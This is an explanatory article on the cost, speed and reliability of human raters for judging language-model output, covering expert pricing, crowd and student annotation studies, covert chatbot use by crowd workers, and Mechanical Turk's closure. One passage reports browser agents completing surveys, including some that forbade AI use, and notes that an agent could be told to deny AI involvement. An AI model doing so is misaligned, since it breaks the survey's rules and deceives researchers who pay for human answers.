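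Recruitment is fast and impersonal compared with OpenAI's early chat rooms. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a former content marketer. An AI interviewer named Melvin questioned her about her CV. Mercor then required a background check and software that monitored her computer. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria for an unnamed client. The project paused two days after she started, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. A client that ends work this abruptly may not find the same trained people available next time.

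### The price of 500 answers

Suppose a hospital wants two oncologists to judge 500 chatbot answers about cancer treatment. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, cite rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists and assume five minutes per judgment in a medical example. The calculation below uses both figures and makes these further assumptions:

- Each oncologist reads all 500 answers and gives each one a single verdict, acceptable or not.
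- They disagree on 22.5% of the answers, as in HealthBench, and a third oncologist settles those 113 cases.
- All three receive two hours of paid training.
- The hospital hires them directly, pays no fee and keeps every judgment.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two oncologists, 1,000 judgments | 83.3 | $41,667 |
| Third oncologist, 113 judgments | 9.4 | $4,708 |
| Training | 6.0 | $3,000 |
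| Total | 98.8 | $49,375 |

That is about $99 per answer, or $44 per usable judgment, compared with $0.24 to $0.86 for the Mechanical Turk workers who rated short stories. If a recruitment firm paid the oncologists 60% to 70% of what it charged, the same work would cost $71,000 to $82,000.

Reading time is the least certain assumption. The direct cost rises to about $142,000 at 15 minutes per answer, and falls to about $10,900 at five minutes per answer and Mercor's average of $110 an hour. Each of the first two oncologists has nearly 42 hours of judging to do, which takes more than eight weeks at five hours a week around clinical work.

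If the hospital only wants to know whether an automatic judge is reliable, it may not need people to rate all 500 answers. Unell and colleagues have several language models score every text, then draw 20 random subsets. They choose the subset on which the models' agreement with the automatic judge is closest to their agreement on the full set, and have people rate only that subset. On average, this method needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. But in a single trial it beat a random sample only 54% of the time, so a team that uses it once can't count on needing fewer ratings.

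### A second specialist or a second answer

Whether the second oncologist is worth the money depends on what the hospital wants to find out. If it wants the share of acceptable answers, the HealthBench figures give a rough estimate of the error:

error² = 0.0043 / specialists + 0.071 / answers + 0.106 / judgments

The first term reflects how much specialists differ in general strictness, the second reflects how much the answers differ in quality, and the third reflects how much specialists disagree over particular answers. The calculation assumes that the specialists share the work equally and that oncologists vary as much as HealthBench's physicians did.

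| Design | Judgments | Cost of judging | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist, 500 answers | 500 | $20,833 | 6.8 |
| One specialist, 1,000 answers | 1,000 | $41,667 | 6.7 |
| Two specialists, 250 different answers each | 500 | $20,833 | 5.0 |
| Two specialists, both judging all 500 | 1,000 | $41,667 | 4.9 |

Differences in strictness between specialists account for only 2.4% of the variation between single verdicts, but a lone specialist is equally strict on every answer, so adding more answers can't average it out. A second specialist therefore helps much more than doubling the number of answers. Splitting the 500 answers between the two is almost as accurate as having both judge all of them, and costs half as much. A sensible compromise is to have both judge the same 100 answers, which shows how much they differ, and split the other 400, for a total of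 600 judgments at a cost of $25,000.

The advice changes when the hospital is choosing between two chatbots, because judging more answers once then reduces error more than judging fewer answers twice. If the same specialists judge both chatbots, most of the effect of strictness cancels out, as it did for the translators who each rated all ten translations. Without the first term in the formula, 1,000 judgments give an error of about 1.3 points for each chatbot when spread over 1,000 answers, and 1.6 when two specialists judge the same 500.

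That holds only while new answers are cheap to obtain. With HealthBench's level of disagreement, buying a second judgment is better once preparing another item costs more than about 1.3 times as much as a judgment. In *GDPval*, a professional's work on one task was worth an average of $361 and a review $86, a ratio of 4.2, so using several graders per task made sense. The same applies when experts write reference answers. The Information describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer advanced questions for OpenAI's models. Each answer took about two hours and so cost about $200, while a five-minute judgment at the same rate would cost about $8.

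Averages don't help when individual verdicts matter, for example if the hospital plans to publish the approved answers as patient leaflets. A second specialist then needs to review every answer, because otherwise the hospital can't tell which verdicts another oncologist would dispute. Even two specialists can miss the same dangerous omission, so it is worth planting a few known errors among the 500 answers, as *LONGEVAL* did when testing freelancers.

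## Two annotation projects that counted discarded answers and waiting time

Two papers from 2026 report figures that most studies leave out. One gives the number of workers whose answers the researcher discarded, and the other gives the time each group of workers took. In both, people labeled human-written text rather than scoring text from a language model. Their accuracy figures don't carry over to rating stories, which has no answer key, but the effects of discards and delays do, because researchers who evaluate generated text hire from the same places and also have to deal with careless answers and misread instructions.

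### The price of labelling "they"

Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people decide what "they" referred to in Reddit comments. The word could mean a group, anyone of a certain kind ("any expert worth their salt") or one particular person ("our lawyer and their trainees"). Each person labelled 48 comments in about an hour. Seven were local students who had done well in linguistics classes, and they received 30 Swiss francs each. The other 66 came from Prolific and earned £15 an hour, and 41 of them had listed "English language" as a skill.

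The students labelled 80.8% of the comments correctly. The 41 self-described experts labelled 68.5% correctly, slightly below the 69.0% for Prolific workers who did not claim expertise. With only seven students, their lead over the crowd was not statistically significant.

Hartmann compares the costs of the students and the 41 self-described experts in two ways and gets opposite results. The last row below applies Hartmann's filter to both groups, which the paper does not do.

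| | Crowd workers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100 labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Cost per 100 correct labels | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| People kept by the filter | 18 of 41 | 2 of 7 |
| Cost per 100 usable labels, as published | $93.33 | $68.75 |
| Cost per 100 usable labels, both groups filtered | $93.33 | $241 |

The crowd was cheaper per correct label, calculated by dividing the price by the share of right answers without discarding anyone. The students look cheaper per usable label, calculated by dividing the price by the share of people kept, but only because Hartmann filtered the crowd and not the students.

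The filter was also stricter than a check for carelessness. Hartmann first removed anyone who scored below chance on a few comments that made sense only with the rest of the Reddit thread, then kept the more accurate half of those who remained. Since 20 of the 48 people were left, about 40 must have passed the first step, so only about eight failed it and the other 20 or so were removed for being in the lower half. The five rejected students must have averaged at least 76% correct, well above the crowd's average. If Hartmann had discarded only the people who failed the first step, the crowd would have cost at most about $51 per 100 usable labels.

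The cost per correct label applies the same measure to both groups, but it makes inaccurate workers look better than they are. Someone who picked one of the three answers at random for each question would get about a third of the questions right, and a buyer without an answer key couldn't tell which ones. With the same allowance for guessing as in the *LONGEVAL* comparison, the crowd knew about 53% of the answers and the students 71%. The cost per 100 known answers is then $78 for the crowd and $97 for the students.

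The crowd's price also appears to leave out Prolific's fee, because £15 for 48 labels alone comes to $40.98 per 100 at about $1.31 to the pound. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, put the fee at 30%, which would raise the crowd's $78 to $101. The two groups therefore cost about the same relative to what they knew, and the students' labels needed less correction.

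Combining many people's answers improved accuracy but was expensive. A majority vote among the students and self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time, but it used at least 13 labels per comment on average, which cost about $6. The best language model, Kimi K3, reached 94.5%. Only one person, a student who scored 95.7%, did better.

### Two days for the crowd, several weeks for students

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the simpler task, people chose the topics a sentence gave an opinion on, such as food or service, and marked each opinion as positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also highlighted the words that named the topic. For "Das Personal war freundlich" ("The staff were friendly"), the right answer is service, positive,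 with "Personal" highlighted.

Fifteen Prolific workers and 15 students did each task. Each person labelled 200 sentences, three people from each group labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the final label. The crowd finished each task within two days. At £9 an hour, both tasks together cost £828 including fees, or £0.41 per sentence and about £0.14 per judgment. Donhauser and colleagues don't report how many submissions they discarded for being too fast.

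The students worked for course credit and took several weeks. The paper also mentions a one-week period, which was probably the deadline for each batch. The research budget didn't have to cover the students' work, but at the crowd workers' wage their time would have been worth roughly £640.

The researchers measured agreement with F1, which is twice the number of labels two people share divided by the total number they gave, scaled so that identical sets score 100. To measure how useful each set of labels was, they gave it to several language models as training data or examples and compared the models' answers with expert labels on 924 other sentences. The model scores below are averages over the four models tested on each task.

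| Source of labels | Agreement, simpler task | Agreement, harder task | Model score, simpler task | Model score, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 79.0 | 32.4 | 82.1 | 57.0 |
| Students | 63.4 | 50.5 | 82.2 | 61.4 |
| Language model (Gemma 3) | 97.2 | 90.2 | 81.8 | 62.5 |
| One expert | not applicable | not applicable | 82.7 | 65.1 |

On the simpler task, the students agreed with one another much less than the crowd did, but their labels were just as useful. Two students had misread the instructions and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as neutral. Agreement dropped sharply in two of the five batches, so each of those batches probably included one of these students, and the other two labellers outvoted them. The researchers then added a warning to the crowd's form, an advantage the students hadn't had.

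The crowd did worse on the harder task. Workers often highlighted half a sentence, or split one phrase into several labels. A majority vote can't fix these errors, because it keeps a label only if at least two people highlighted exactly the same words. If one person highlights "Personal", another "Das Personal" and the third the whole sentence, the opinion about the staff disappears from the data. The crowd ended up with 1,040 labels and the students with 1,092, while the expert had 1,426.

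Gemma 3's high agreement shows only that the model labeled consistently across five runs. Its labels were still about as useful as the students' on both tasks, and they cost no more than $0.0025 per sentence.

The expert's labels gave the best results on average, but the paper doesn't measure the cost of expert labelling from scratch. The expert was a doctoral student who had helped check the original labels when the dataset was made, and who spent several hours reviewing them. The student accepted 1,333, revised 92 and removed 10. The test labels followed the same updated guidelines as the expert's labels, which may account for some of the expert's lead.

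### Students as raters

Students can have relevant training, and university researchers can reach them without a platform. But there are few of them, and recruiting unpaid ones is slow. Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to people from several sources and counted respondents as high quality if they passed most attention checks and met several other conditions. Psychology students who took part for course credit cost nothing, but recruiting them took a 14-week semester, compared with days on the paid platforms.

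About 53% of the students counted as high-quality respondents, compared with 68% of people on Prolific and 26% on Mechanical Turk. Many students failed because they abandoned the survey and restarted it, which left duplicate records. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on Mechanical Turk. These figures come from an eight-minute survey, so they measure how attentive people were but not how well they would judge a story.

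Other projects pay students. For *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), five students rated generated text at $0.50 per example. The researchers first spent six hours on the task themselves to make sure this rate came to at least the minimum wage. *StoryAlign* (2026) hired English students under contract to score stories and checked a random sample of their work after every 50 sets. The project spent about $10,000, including building and maintaining its own rating site.

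### What causes the delays

Researchers can find crowd workers quickly unless their filters are narrow. Prolific's *How long does it take to recruit participants for my study?* guarantees no timeframe but advises researchers to contact support if nobody has started within two hours. Hartmann accepted only women aged 20 to 27, expecting them to know the newer uses of "they" best. Hartmann could not also require a linguistics degree because too few people on Prolific would have qualified.

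Replacing bad answers takes extra time because someone has to find them first. For *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation* (2025), crowd workers used supplied passages to write answers to questions. The researchers collected 903 answers and had to repeat 86. They paid $2.50 per answer, but pilots, fees and tax brought the total to $2,610, or $2.89 per answer.

With freelancers, much of the delay comes before the work starts. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers posted a job on Upwork, read proposals and answers to screening questions, made a shortlist and held 90-minute interviews. They paid everyone they interviewed $30 to $40 an hour, including those they rejected. That much screening makes sense for a job of one to three months but not for five hours of rating. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) used a ten-minute interview and required candidates to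 answer nine of ten test questions correctly.

Upwork doesn't guarantee same-day hiring, and its service for finding people who can start immediately is still a limited trial. Freelancers also have other clients. Russell and colleagues gave their freelancers a week for each batch of 60 articles, although a batch took only six to eight hours of work.

Experts are often the hardest annotators to find, and getting them to agree takes time. The two experts who labelled the restaurant test sentences worked in five batches and discussed their disagreements after each one. Their agreement on the harder task rose from 63 in the first batch to 77 in the last, and they later revised another 48 sentences.

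Such discussions can also expose faults in the instructions. Hartmann's guide classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many people gave them the label for anyone of a certain kind. Hartmann later revised the scheme. If raters had been able to ask questions, they might have revealed the problem in the first batch.

### A schedule for 600 judgments

Suppose a researcher has already written the instructions and wants three ratings for each of 200 short stories. In this schedule, S marks a duration based on a source and A marks an assumption.

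| Step | Crowd workers | Freelancers | Recruited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | included in rating | 3 days (A) | 10 days (A) |
| Interviewing and testing | none | 2 days (A) | 2 days (A) |
| Rating | 2 days (S) | 5 days (S) | 7 days (A) |
| Checking and correcting | 3 days (A) | 2 days (A) | 3 days (A) |
| Total | 5 days | 12 days | 22 days |

The sourced inputs are:

- Each story takes 87.3 seconds, the average for the teachers who rated GPT-2's stories for Karpinska and colleagues. That makes 14.6 hours of rating in total.
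- The crowd finishes a round in two days, as it did for Donhauser and colleagues.
- About a third of the crowd's answers are unusable, based on the Prolific figure from Douglas and colleagues.
- Freelancers work six to eight hours a week, the pace that Russell and colleagues allowed.
- Half of the freelancers pass the test, as in *RANKGEN*.

The remaining inputs are assumptions:

- Everyone reads at the teachers' pace.
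- The researcher hires 30 crowd workers for 20 stories each, then 15 more to replace the unusable answers.
- The other two routes use three raters each, who do just under five hours of rating and then meet for two hours to discuss the stories on which they disagree most.

All three routes take 21 to 23 paid hours, so the price depends mainly on hourly rates and fees. Waiting times differ mostly because it takes time to find people and fit the work around their other commitments. The freelancer route takes 12 days, compared with about a week for earlier story ratings on Upwork, because this schedule adds a test and a meeting.

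The ten days for finding experts is the least certain figure. A researcher who already knows three suitable teachers could skip most of that search and finish in about 12 days. A project that rehired freelancers who had already passed the test would take about seven days, only two more than one using crowd workers.

The crowd's advantage in speed grows with the size of the job. For 6,000 judgments, each of three freelancers would need about 49 hours of work, which would take roughly seven weeks at the same pace. A researcher using a crowd could instead hire ten times as many people, provided enough meet the requirements.

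## Language model use by crowd workers and the closure of Mechanical Turk

Crowd workers' speed and low price are useful only if the workers make the judgments themselves. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a worker has been able to paste a text into a chatbot, submit its answer and collect the fee. The client then pays perhaps 30 cents for an answer it could have got directly from the model for a fraction of a cent.

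The damage is greatest when researchers use human ratings to check a model judge. Suppose people who read the texts agree with the judge on 70% of items, and the rest submit the judge model's own answers. Even though the judge hasn't changed, measured agreement rises to 73% if a tenth of the ratings come from the model and to 85% if half do.

### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave Mechanical Turk workers a job that ChatGPT could do easily. Each worker read a medical paper's abstract of about 400 words and summarised it in about 100, for $1. Around 1 June 2023, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries. The researchers removed duplicates, leaving 46.

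The task came from a 2019 study, so the researchers already had 128 summaries written by people before ChatGPT existed. They had ChatGPT write 320 more and used both sets to train a classifier, a program that estimates how likely it is that ChatGPT wrote a text. The classifier was right on 99% of the summaries held back from training. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

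The form also recorded keystrokes, including copying and pasting. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but many had pasted phrases from the abstract, so pasting alone is weak evidence of model use. Better evidence comes from 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no wording with the abstract, ten of which the classifier labeled as model-written. It labeled none of the five fully typed summaries as model-written, but five summaries picked at random would have given the same result about 12% of the time.

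The published estimate of 33% to 46% comes from applying two probability thresholds to the classifier's output. Of the 46 summaries, 21 were rated more than 50% likely to be model-written, and 15 more than 98% likely. Chance adds more uncertainty than the choice of threshold, with 95% confidence intervals of 31% to 61% for the lower threshold and 20% to 45% for the higher one. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reported the result under the heading "Nearly half the workers were using AI". That heading is far too broad for a study of 44 people doing one task, which the researchers chose partly because a model could do it easily.

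Workers have less reason to use a language model when rating a story from 1 to 5 than when writing text. Writing 100 words takes minutes, but clicking a number takes a second, and a worker who doesn't want to read can click at random faster than a chatbot can answer. The Mechanical Turk worker who spent a median of 13 seconds per story didn't need ChatGPT to work that quickly.

Raters are more tempted to use a language model when they must check claims against a long document or explain their scores. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants, mostly for poor explanations, but workers can now pass that check easily with a chatbot. Model use is also harder to detect in ratings than in summaries, because a score has no writing style and a worker can read it off another screen and click it without pasting anything.

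### From a third of summaries to 1% of submissions

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) repeated the summary task on Prolific a month later. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed people on both platforms about drones and privacy, and asked for some written answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) had Prolific workers donate their ChatGPT histories, and matched the histories to the studies the workers had completed.

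| Study | Platform and date | Work | Share with suspected model help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Medical summaries | 33% to 46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, July 2023 | Medical summaries | 33% to 35% |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, July to August 2025 | Five-minute survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, July to August 2025 | Five-minute survey | 83.7% |
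| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | Studies of all kinds | 1% |

Xu and Malkin flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted using a model. The Mechanical Turk and Prolific participants all lived in the United States and had approval rates above 98%. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants had closely related IP addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Some of them may have been working together or running several accounts, so the 83.7% figure may not be typical of workers there.

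On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of the flagged participants answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Three leading chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin suspect that people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. If so, ratings in such a survey would be unreliable because of carelessness. But 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific, so the difference may have more to do with the platform than with model use.

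Sehgal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they could read what workers had asked ChatGPT. They examined 712,930 submissions by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these people, 68.4% had used it for a study at least once, but it contributed to only 7,100 submissions (about 1%). The rate did not rise detectably in more than three years.

About half of those 7,100 submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, or roughly one in 190 of all submissions. At that rate, a rating job split among 30 workers would have about a one in seven chance of including at least one such case. But longer and better-paid studies had higher rates, so an hour of checking summaries is probably riskier than a short survey.

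The 1% figure could be too low, because it covers only ChatGPT and 76.5% of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month. People willing to share their chat logs may also have had less to hide. But the figure could be too high, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the 2,500 Prolific workers in a separate survey by the same team.

Language model use in a third of medical summaries is compatible with use in 1% of all submissions, because few studies ask for work that a model does so much faster than a person. A researcher planning a rating task should therefore start from an estimate of 1% and raise it if the task requires long reading or written reasons.

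### What countermeasures achieved

Explicitly asking workers not to use a model reduces its use somewhat. In a second Prolific experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the summary task. The classifier's estimate of model use was 27.6% with no precautions. It fell to 15.9% when the task directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it. Asking workers to write "in your own words" made almost no difference.

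These precautions had a drawback. Among summaries classified as human-written, those by workers who had received the direct request kept 6.2% less of the essential vocabulary. Using images is also less effective now that chatbots can read screenshots. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text indicated that they had used a model, only 11 admitted it when asked afterwards.

Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific workers promise to answer without AI, and none met the criteria for suspected use, compared with four of 50 who had made no promise. The difference is too small to rule out chance. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers disabled pasting instead. Suspected use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about combining personal data. Another 13.7% left no keystroke record, apparently because they had tampered with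 the page. Xu and Malkin recommend letting workers paste and recording when they do.

Recording what workers copy from a rating form would be useful, because a worker who wants a model's verdict has to get the story out of the page. A worker who selects the full text of every story before scoring it deserves a closer look. This record would miss screenshots, and some workers may copy a sentence only to look up a word.

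Programs that operate a web browser could complete a whole task without the worker. Xu and Malkin tested three such agents in February 2026, with 90 attempts each. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 surveys, but none of the 30 that asked respondents not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed seven of those 30. When a survey asked about AI use, the agents disclosed it on 61 of 63 completed forms, although a dishonest worker could instruct an agent to deny it.

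A video question is a stronger barrier for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents and 17% of agent runs passed a video check. Such a check would not stop a person from watching the video and then asking a chatbot for the ratings.

Workers rarely lose money for using a language model. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found. Where the instructions had prohibited AI, researchers approved all 60 of the assisted submissions on which they had made a payment decision. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, not ratings.

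Twenty-one of the 408 workers accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions, and excluding them lowers the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. A single researcher sees too little of each worker's output to identify such workers, but the platform could, because it has their work from hundreds of studies.

### What researchers notice, and what they do themselves

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, most often to evaluate model output, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The number whose workers used them is probably higher, since experienced researchers noticed it more often.

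The most common clues were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Speed may be a poor clue, because the flagged participants in Xu and Malkin's survey took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes, compared with six), although this difference was not statistically significant. Fast work is still a good reason to check a rating, but mainly because the worker may not have read the text.

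Six of the 44 kept suspected model answers in their data without marking or separating them. Anyone who uses such a dataset to test a model judge cannot correct for this.

None of these studies measured model use by freelancers or hired experts. Expertise alone doesn't prevent it, since nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use, though nobody had asked them not to and they weren't paid by the item. A client who hires a freelancer can agree on the rules in advance, ask about a surprising score and decline to rehire. Hourly pay also reduces the reward for finishing quickly, but a flat fee for checking claims about a long book restores it.

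### When the crowd agrees less than the models

Even crowd workers who label texts without a language model may add little if a model applies the instructions better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared people and models on 14 yes/no tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text concerned gun control or contained negative campaigning. The three authors and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per task, using the same written rules.

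On the seven tasks with higher agreement, the average Krippendorff's alpha among the authors was 0.61. All the models except Mistral-7B, the oldest, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven tasks, the authors' average was 0.28, and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

The researchers then recruited 165 people in the United States through CloudResearch Connect, about 11 for each version of the task. These workers agreed with the authors less than the models did, on both the easier and the harder tasks. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so careless reading is a more likely explanation for the lower agreement than widespread chatbot use.

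The comparison has several weaknesses. The authors were doctoral students in political science, but they had no training in these tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. GPT-5.5 helped write the rules and was one of the models tested, so the wording may have suited models better than people. Each crowd worker labelled only 20 texts, half of them chosen because the models disagreed about them most. Such texts lower agreement for any group, so comparing the crowd's scores with the models' averages for all 100 texts would be unfair.

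Better rules may have helped more than changing the labellers would have. For one task, the researchers defined the category more clearly and explained how to label mixed cases. Agreement among the researchers themselves, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 or more. Mistral-7B and another small model did worse with the longer rules.

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues suggested that crowd workers could come to be used to catch models' mistakes. The newer results are evidence against this for tasks with written rules. Crowd workers were also more divided on the texts that divided the models, so a crowd vote would be least reliable on the texts where a second opinion is needed. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers review those texts themselves and use them to improve the rules.

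Crowds remain useful for learning what ordinary readers like, because a model whose judgments match those of three political scientists is no substitute for asking them. Secret chatbot use does the most harm on such questions, because the client is paying for the workers' own opinions and gets a chatbot's output instead.

### The end of Mechanical Turk

Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026. News of a full closure followed on 25 August, and the site shut permanently on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters then had until 30 October to review finished work and pay bonuses.

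The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon services: SageMaker Ground Truth, which manages data labelling, and Augmented AI, which sends a model's output to people for review. Both services continue for existing customers with other sources of labour. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that they also stopped accepting new customers on 30 July. A June table by Classmethod (2026), a Japanese cloud-computing company, lists no end date for either service, but it also listed none for the use of Mechanical Turk in SageMaker.

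Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". News reports often mentioned the 2023 estimate of model use alongside the closure, but Amazon did not connect the two in its notice.

Workers had about five weeks to find other income. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only some of them saw the notice on the site and that most learned of it from one another. Amazon emailed workers two days later. Kauffman, who started on the platform in 2015 after an illness made working from home necessary, rejects the argument that workers freely chose the low pay. Many carers and disabled people had little other work they could do from home.

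Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, calls the end of Mechanical Turk "bittersweet, but not unexpected" in In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*. Pawloski describes years of declining investment and says requesters could refuse to pay for finished work without consequences. Turkopticon had helped more than 1,000 workers overturn mistaken suspensions and kept a database of over half a million reviews of requesters.

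It is unclear how many people lost their livelihood. Amazon's figure of more than 500,000 workers comes from its product documentation, and the company did not disclose how many were still active, as The Next Web points out. Pawloski knew of some people who still worked on the site full time.

### Where to hire now

Amazon has not named a replacement, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are the closest substitutes for short tasks that need many people. Upwork suits jobs in which a few tested people do many hours of work.

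*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) notes that Prolific advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants" in July 2025. An identity check makes it harder for one person to run several accounts, which may have been a serious problem on Mechanical Turk. But it can't show whether a given answer came from the account holder, another person or a language model. Prolific also restricts when researchers may reject work and requires them to give participants a second chance at comprehension questions, so a client should read those rules before designing a test.

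The platform's fee affects the total less than the share of usable answers does. The 600 story ratings in the earlier schedule take 14.6 hours and cost $219 at $15 an hour. Mechanical Turk's former 20% fee would have raised this to $263, and the 30% fee that Douglas and colleagues reported for Prolific in 2023 would raise it to $285. If a third of the answers were unusable, getting 600 usable ones at the 20% fee would cost $394.

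### Repeating older studies

Many published results can no longer be repeated on the platform that produced them. Of the 100 researchers with crowdsourcing experience surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues, 47 had used Mechanical Turk. Karpinska and colleagues were able to run the same batch there on three different days to see how much the ratings varied. Anyone who wants to check an old result now has to use another platform, with different workers, pay and entry rules, so a different outcome wouldn't show that the original was wrong.

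Returning to Mechanical Turk in its last years would not have solved this, because new samples of its workers were no longer comparable with old ones, even with the same filters. Workers rated GPT-2's stories for the 2021 paper before ChatGPT was released, while in 2025, 41 of 49 survey responses from the site's workers showed signs of model use.

Studies with an answer key are the easiest to continue. New raters can take *LONGEVAL*'s test of planted errors, and their accuracy can be compared whichever site they come from. For stories, a researcher can have the new raters score some of the original texts before any new ones. If they find a similar gap between the human stories and GPT-2's, the researcher can compare their ratings of newer models with the old results more confidently. If the gap is different, the researcher learns that the ratings may not be comparable before spending the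 main budget.

Requesters have also lost access to the workers they had already tested, including the 12 whom Zhang and colleagues found. The private qualifications that identified these workers can no longer be used to reach them, so a team that wants the same reliability must pay to test workers elsewhere.

Most papers in the survey by Karpinska and colleagues did not report what Mechanical Turk workers were paid. Their authors can still look this up, because Amazon is keeping requesters' transaction histories available until 28 January 2027.
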